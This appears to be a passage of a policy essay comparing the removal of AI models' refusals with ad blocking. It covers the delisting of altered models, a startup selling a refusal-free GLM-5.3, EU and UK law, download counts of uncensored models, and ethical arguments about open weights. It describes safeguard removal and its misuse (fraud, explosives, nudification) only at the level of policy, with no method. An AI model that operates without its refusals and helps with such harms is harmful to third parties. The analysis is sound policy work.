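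Browser extension stores have had this kind of power over ad blockers for years. In January 2017, Google removed AdNauseam, which had 60,000 users, from the Chrome Web Store. AdNauseam blocks ads and also clicks on them automatically to confuse the companies that build profiles of readers. Google cited its right to remove any product at its sole discretion. It denied that the clicking was the reason and said it removed AdNauseam for both blocking and hiding ads, although other extensions that did the same stayed in the store.

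Some people then installed AdNauseam through a Chrome setting meant for developers, and Google responded by marking the extension as malware. Firefox users could still install it. Google had also removed Adblock Plus and similar apps from its Android store in 2013 because they interfered with other apps, but Android let people install them from elsewhere.

Google could disable AdNauseam on people's computers because it runs the store and makes the browser. Hugging Face has only the equivalent of the store, so existing copies of an altered model keep working after it is delisted. Delisting is therefore more like the Android removals than the later action against AdNauseam.

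Hosts probably have more influence over very large models. A small altered model fits on a memory stick and runs on a decent laptop. But KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report on a large open-weight model from Z.AI, puts the model's minimum requirement at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware barrier brutal. Concordia AI and Z.AI likewise expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced people, because running and fine-tuning them takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Most other people who want a version without refusals will need somebody to run it for them, which gives legislators another company to regulate, at least until hardware gets cheaper or smaller models become as capable.

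### Companies that sell models without refusals

Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, runs such a service. On 31 August 2026 it launched a commercial model based on Z.AI's GLM-5.3, with the refusals removed. Wright reports that the company describes its product as AI that "doesn't say no".

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, announcing the model on 14 August and publishing the weights on 28 August. According to KIberblick, it delayed the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and it wanted to strengthen its protections first. By Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but was worse than both at exploiting them. Three days after Z.AI published the weights, Abliteration was selling access to a version without refusals, despite any protections Z.AI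 had added.

Abliteration's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its intended customers as red teams (who attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do), trust and safety departments, producers of artificial training data, machine learning researchers, and defence and government users. These customers are plausible, because a company training a filter to recognise threats needs examples of threats, which ordinary models may refuse to write. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* quotes co-founder Devon as saying the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible". Some security firms find such tools valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

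The company keeps some limits. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and they can't generate images or video. Its terms, in *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, allow security testing only with written permission from the target system's owner. The company says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts. It also sells an optional control layer, so a business can buy a model without refusals and add back the ones it wants. The layer checks each request against the customer's rules, then allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates it.

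But the company would probably struggle to enforce its terms consistently. SC Media reports that the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Under its *Zero Retention* (2026) policy, it doesn't store customers' requests or the model's replies by default, only details such as the time, the number of tokens and the billing records. Businesses with confidential data have good reason to want this, but if a customer used the model to attack a company, Abliteration might have no record of what the customer had asked for.

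Critics of the product think it is too dangerous to sell this way. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared models with their refusals removed to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm, according to SC Media. The investor and podcaster Ejaaz Amahadeen warned of a grey market in altered copies of leading models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was alarmed that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation".

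McGuire is close to right about rules on refusals. No federal policy requires developers to include particular safeguards, as Wright notes, and the voluntary framework exempts open-source models. Abliteration is based in California, but the labelling duty in that state's Transparency Act doesn't cover text, which is all the company's models produce. In the EU, removing refusals from GLM-5.3 would almost certainly use too little computing to make Abliteration the provider of a new general-purpose model. If it offers its service there, it has general transparency duties under the AI Act, such as making sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but these don't concern refusals. Z.AI could try to enforce the model's licence, which KIberblick says is not the permissive MIT licence. It would need to show that Abliteration had broken a term and overcome doubts about whether anyone owns a model's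 weights.

Under general law, Abliteration could still be liable if it knowingly helped a customer commit a crime. *Cox v. Sony* limits companies' liability for their customers' copyright infringement but doesn't settle when a company is responsible for helping with hacking or fraud.

The EU is also extending its rules on defective products to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Gomes expects these rules to cover companies that deploy modified models. The directive treats a business that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, so a company that removed a safeguard could have to compensate anyone injured as a result. The rules don't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so they could affect a company such as Abliteration, but not a hobbyist who uploads the same model for free.

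Legislators could regulate Abliteration fairly easily. It has an office, paying customers and server-side control, so a law could require it to check identities, keep records or restore certain refusals. Axel Springer could likewise sue eyeo because it was a company in Cologne rather than a scattered group of volunteers. But a law against one seller wouldn't remove the model. Fame Systems' *Cybersecurity & Protection* reports that other altered versions of GLM-5.3 were already public when Abliteration launched its own, and that the company's business is mainly hosting. Closing the company would mostly affect customers who can't run such a large model themselves.

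### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Legislators have been more willing to ban a product when its harmful purpose is obvious. Nudification apps, whose victims include schoolchildren, turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says open-source models have made the technology cheaper and easier to get, and cites over 200 million visits to nudification sites in the first half of 2024. The EU banned these apps in an amendment to the AI Act that also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

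The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as a website where people upload photographs. Its bans apply to anyone who puts a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. They clearly cover a company that turns an open-weight image model into a nudification app. Someone who publishes only the weights has a better argument that they have supplied a model and not a system. Releasing the whole app as free software is no defence, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices.

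The ban appears to cover both apps built to make such pictures and general image tools that lack reasonable measures to prevent them. If regulators apply it that way, it will come closer than any other EU rule to a legal requirement to keep a safeguard. A business that removed an image model's protection against sexual images of real people and offered the result as an app could break the law before anyone misused the app. Regulators also wouldn't need to measure how much computing the removal took. This approach is possible because the ban targets one harm that hardly anybody defends. A similar rule about security testing would be much harder to write, since the same answer can help a defender or an attacker.

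### The person who uses the model

Laws that apply to users mostly punish harmful uses of a model, not the removal of its safeguards. Breaking into a computer is the same crime whether or not the person used an altered model. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, whatever model produced them. The EU's AI Act generally doesn't impose duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so its nudification ban mainly concerns businesses. National criminal law governs cases such as a teenager using a nudification app on a classmate's photograph.

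Britain has gone further for one kind of model. A bill its government introduced in February 2025 made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence covers copies on private disks, which rules for developers or hosts cannot reach. The police still have to find those copies, most likely while searching a device for another reason.

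Making it a general offence to possess a model without refusals would be hard to justify. It would cover researchers who test safeguards, novelists who want franker crime fiction, and people with older models that were never trained to refuse. It would also be nearly impossible to enforce, because a model running offline sends no traffic that would reveal its owner. Ad blocking was easier to police, since websites can often detect when a visitor isn't loading their ads, but publishers still sued toolmakers rather than readers.

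## Does removing a safeguard affect other people as blocking an ad does?

About three in ten internet users block ads. Far fewer people probably use AI models with safeguards removed, but nobody knows how many, because such models can run offline. The best figures are counts of downloads and uploaded files.

### How many people override

eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) estimates that 1.1 billion people blocked ads in the last quarter of 2025, or 30 per cent of internet users. The number of people had grown by 13 per cent since 2023. eyeo counted anyone who had taken a step to use a product with ad blocking as a feature, such as an extension, a browser or a VPN. It combined its own data with figures from other companies and estimates of market share. eyeo has a commercial reason to prefer a large number, and its definition may include people who chose a browser for other reasons.

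Surveys of current use give similar results. EMARKETER's *FAQ on ad blocking* cites one in which 21 per cent of consumers used ad blockers regularly and another 11 per cent occasionally. It also cites a YouGov figure of 52 per cent, but that includes everyone who had ever installed or used one. Many people who use ad blockers still see some ads. According to eyeo, more than 400 million use blockers that let "acceptable ads" through.

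*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counts 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face whose names, labels or descriptions suggest that someone had removed a model's safeguards. Most hold a single model, and together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads by 9 September 2025. One popular ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million alone. The total for the repositories may include some models that never lost their refusals, because the search terms included "roleplay", and about a tenth of the repositories had no download figures.

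*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, implies a much higher total. It found 11,598 models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million downloads. The study used machine learning to identify the models, so it may have included some that a keyword search would miss, or some popular ones that didn't belong.

Neither total measures how many people use these models. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and that someone who runs a model on a new device or a new cloud server may have to download it again. The totals also leave out copies shared in other ways.

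*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted files rather than downloads. It used keyword searches and an AI classifier to find 3,471 original altered models posted on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies, most of which were easier to run on a home computer. Production rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338 after an automated tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025.

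10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended such models. The classifier labelled 25 per cent of them explicitly malicious, for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest ambiguous. Nobody checked these labels against human judgements. The share of users who are malicious could also differ from 25 per cent, because one project may have thousands of users and another none, and criminals have little reason to publish their software.

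### Why the same share can mean different things

A hypothetical example shows why we can learn little about harm from these counts. Suppose a news site would earn $1 million a year if nobody blocked its ads, but 13 per cent of readers block them, the share Forbes once estimated for its own site. The site loses about $130,000, assuming those readers would have seen as many ads as everyone else. If it persuades half of them to stop, it recovers about $65,000, almost regardless of which half it persuades.

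Suppose ten million people use an open-weight model, and one in a thousand runs it without its safeguards. Most of those ten thousand people may be writing lurid fiction or testing their employer's network, but if one in a thousand of them wants to do serious harm, that is ten people. If a measure halves the number of unrestricted copies, the five thousand people who give up are probably the least determined, and all ten of the dangerous ones may still have their copies, even though the measure sounds as successful as the publisher's.

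The total harm then depends on what those ten people attempt, and on whether the model helps them do something they couldn't have done otherwise. If it helps one of them run a small phone scam, the victims may lose less than the publisher did, but if it helps one start an epidemic, the damage could exceed the combined advertising income of every website. Knowing that one user in a thousand removes safeguards doesn't help tell these cases apart.

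The two kinds of harm partly overlap. If people use altered image models to make sexual pictures of classmates, halving the number who do so might well spare about half the victims. Ad blocking can also do sudden damage, because a small site that barely covers its costs may close after losing 13 per cent of its income, leaving all its readers without it. Altered models can also affect people who have nothing to do with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

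Evidence of harm from altered text models is still mostly anecdotal. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. When a user on a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls, another user recommended a tool for removing a model's refusals. Neither case shows that an attack took place or that the model made a difference.

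Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, but weak, because models then were less capable than today's.

### The ethics of blocking ads

James Williams defends ad blocking in *Why It's OK to Block Ads*, a 2015 essay on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. He thinks both sides of the debate have overlooked attention, which becomes scarce when information is plentiful. Companies funded by advertising design their products to maximise measures such as time on site, while their users have goals such as spending more time with their children. Williams argues that small distractions can, over the years, keep people from living as they want and even weaken their ability to decide what they want. He puts the burden of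 proof on advertisers and suggests that blocking ads may be a moral obligation.

Williams admits that a reader who blocks ads still uses a product designed to hold their attention. His argument therefore depends partly on enough people blocking ads to force companies to change how they make money. By eyeo's count, more than a billion people now block ads, but much of the web still runs on advertising.

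Other defences of ad blocking don't need such a large effect. Many ad blockers also protect privacy by stopping trackers, and they keep out some malicious ads. Zambrano and Pickard (2018), in *A defense of ad blocking and consumer inattention*, compare ad blocking to older ways of avoiding ads, such as changing the television channel. They argue that the ease of ad blocking makes no moral difference, because there would be nothing wrong with wearing glasses that turned opaque in front of a billboard.

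Critics call ad blocking free riding, because people who block ads read articles funded by the ads that other readers see. Douglas, in *(When) Is Adblocking Wrong?*, compares this to a professor who seems to wrong his colleagues by drinking the department's coffee without ever putting 20p in the honesty box. But Douglas also describes buyers on a second-hand sales site who always bargain sellers down to their lowest price. They don't seem to wrong anyone, even though the site survives only because other buyers pay more.

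One possible explanation is that the coffee drinkers have accepted a shared rule about paying, while shoppers have no rule against bargaining. Douglas doubts that readers have accepted a rule against blocking ads, so he thinks the free-riding objection probably fails.

He takes more seriously the objection that a publisher owns its articles and can set conditions for reading them. Zambrano and Pickard infer that most publishers don't make seeing ads a condition, since few shut out readers who block them. Douglas replies that a shop without security guards still expects its customers to pay.

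Douglas thinks readers infringe a site's rights if they evade its clear demand to turn off their blockers. They might be justified if the site's ads track people without consent, but they could also switch off the blocker on sites that behave well. He thinks ad blocking is most clearly wrong when a site makes its demand plain, gives readers credible information about its ads, and doesn't burden them unduly, for example because it sells a cheap ad-free version or because readers can easily do without the site. Forbes made its demand plain in 2015 but couldn't fully vouch for its ads.

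### Do the same arguments apply to safeguards?

The argument that people should control their own devices applies fairly well here, since someone who has lawfully downloaded a model has a good claim to decide how it runs on their computer. But that control doesn't entitle them to use the computer against other people. Williams's argument about attention doesn't help much, because an ad interrupts a reader who came for something else, while a model refuses only after the user has asked it for something.

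Privacy is a reason to run a model locally, but users can do that with the safeguards in place. Privacy would justify removing a safeguard only if the safeguard exposed their data, for instance by sending their requests to the developer. The security argument mostly favours keeping safeguards. An ad blocker can keep hostile code off a device, but removing a model's refusals doesn't protect the device, and people who download an altered model have to trust whoever altered it.

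The free-riding objection is weaker for models than for ads, because users don't help fund a free model by accepting its refusals. In another of Douglas's examples, which fits better, five farmers agree to treat the waste water they discharge into a shared lake, but one breaks the agreement and still benefits from the cleaner water. People who use open models have a similar interest in one another's behaviour, since serious misuse could lead governments to restrict the models for everyone. Someone who commits fraud with an altered model puts other people's access at risk, while a novelist who uses the same model for a crime story does not.

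Whether removing a safeguard wrongs the model's developer depends largely on the licence. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 has already agreed to let people change it. If a publisher consents to ad blocking, that settles most of the moral question, because the publisher bears most of the loss. The developer's consent settles less, because someone could use the modified model to defraud other people, and the developer can't consent for them.

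Douglas also asks whether people who block ads share the blame for what the toolmaker does, such as charging publishers to let their ads through. He leaves this open, partly because one user makes no real difference to the toolmaker. A person who uploads an altered model may be more closely involved in any harm that follows, since their file could help a particular criminal. How much blame they deserve would depend on what they could foresee, and perhaps on how easily the criminal could have found another copy.

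### Whom the safeguard protects

A safeguard that stops a model from encouraging self-harm protects the user. Adults have a fair claim to turn it off, as they might turn off an ad blocker and accept the risk. That claim is weaker for a child or someone in a crisis, and whoever uploads an altered model can't know who will use it. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that altered models can be cheerfully encouraging about building a bomb, and worried about their effect on an isolated person. A safeguard against that encouragement protects bystanders as well as the user.

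Refusals to help with weapons, fraud or sexual images of real people protect third parties, and users have no right to waive that protection. The arguments for ad blocking give the least support to removing these refusals, because those arguments mostly concern what people may keep away from themselves.

Some refusals, such as refusing to tell a crude joke, mainly protect the developer's reputation. Removing them harms hardly anyone, and the developer can truthfully say that it didn't make the altered version.

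Other safeguards reflect government censorship. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, and Özcan and colleagues describe them as mainly concerned with matters such as content control. If a model avoids a political subject because of such rules, removing the refusal lets people read what a government wants to keep from them. This is a strong reason to remove it, and in some ways a stronger one than the reasons for blocking an ad.

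It is hard to tell how often people remove refusals for this purpose. 10a Labs found that 38 per cent of the altered models and copies it counted were based on Chinese models, but it attributes this mainly to how widely available Alibaba's Qwen models are.

Tests of altered models can also mix up these different kinds of refusal. Sokhansanj gave 20 altered models 50 "unsafe" requests, and they complied with 80.0 per cent on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unaltered models. Some of the requests reflected Chinese rules and others reflected the EU's AI Act. The altered models refused less, but some of the extra answers may have been dangerous and others merely unwelcome to a government.

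People often remove all these refusals together. An ad blocker lets a reader exempt a single site, but someone who wants frank answers about politics may end up with a model that will also help with fraud. Douglas's objection to blocking every site's ads applies here too. Anyone who can remove only the refusals they have good reason to object to should leave the others alone. Being selective is harder with a model than with an ad blocker, because a model's refusals aren't separate items on a list.

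### Good reasons to remove a safeguard

Some professionals need models that don't refuse. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Hunter said the police could use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Researchers who test safeguards also have to try to defeat them, as Hossain and colleagues did.

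Other users are tired of models that refuse harmless requests. A nurse might ask about a fatal dose to avoid giving one. Document-processing tools made up 16 per cent of the projects that 10a Labs found, the same share as cybersecurity tools. Perhaps their makers don't want a model to stop halfway through a set of police reports because one of them describes a violent crime.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created an automated tool for removing refusals, told NPR that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". Like Williams, he objects to a few companies shaping what everyone else sees. That objection is a good argument against letting those companies decide which opinions a model may express, but a much less convincing one for giving everyone help with explosives.

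Many of these reasons also justify removing a safeguard privately. A security company, for example, can alter its own copy of a model without releasing it. Publishing the altered model helps smaller teams that lack the skill to make one, but it also helps the criminals they are defending against. Volunteers who publish an ad-blocking filter list don't face this problem, because their rules are of little use for harming other people. As automated tools make safeguards easier to remove, though, keeping an altered model private will make less difference.

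### Should developers release the weights at all?

Developers could avoid much of this problem by not publishing weights. A public argument about openness began in July 2026 in response to reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Twenty-five organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI soon joined them, while Anthropic had not signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by early August. In a passage Willison quotes, the letter argues that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

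NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, and compared them to open-source software, according to Fortune (2026). The comparison is partly right, because outsiders can examine both for faults. But when somebody finds a security flaw in open-source software, most users want the repaired version, while people who want a model that won't refuse have no reason to replace it with one that will.

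Gomes argues that restricting open models could make misuse harder to see, because people might turn to unofficial channels or to providers in countries with weaker rules. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools, and a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increased total harm. German readers could also find an ad blocker elsewhere if a court stopped eyeo, yet Springer evidently still thinks the case is worth pursuing.

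Gomes's other argument is about dependence. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only practical way to use AI without sending data abroad. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, similarly thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this benefit but warns that open models also allow misuse nobody can monitor.

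The case for holding back some abilities starts from that loss of control. *Media Monitor* reports that in September Anthropic called Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it.

Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says his company has never advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States, and he says this danger is the same whether or not the weights are open.

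Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to prioritize safer open models because most capable open models are now Chinese. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which abilities are too dangerous to release, and whether one developer's restraint achieves anything if another soon publishes a similar model.

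The delay is probably short. Hedlin cites a July estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A few months could still be valuable in cybersecurity, because companies can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. The same delay would be less useful against a biological weapon, since vaccines and other defences usually take longer to prepare than a software patch. Holding back biological knowledge would therefore work much better if other developers did the same. They could filter that knowledge out of the training text and still release the rest of the model.
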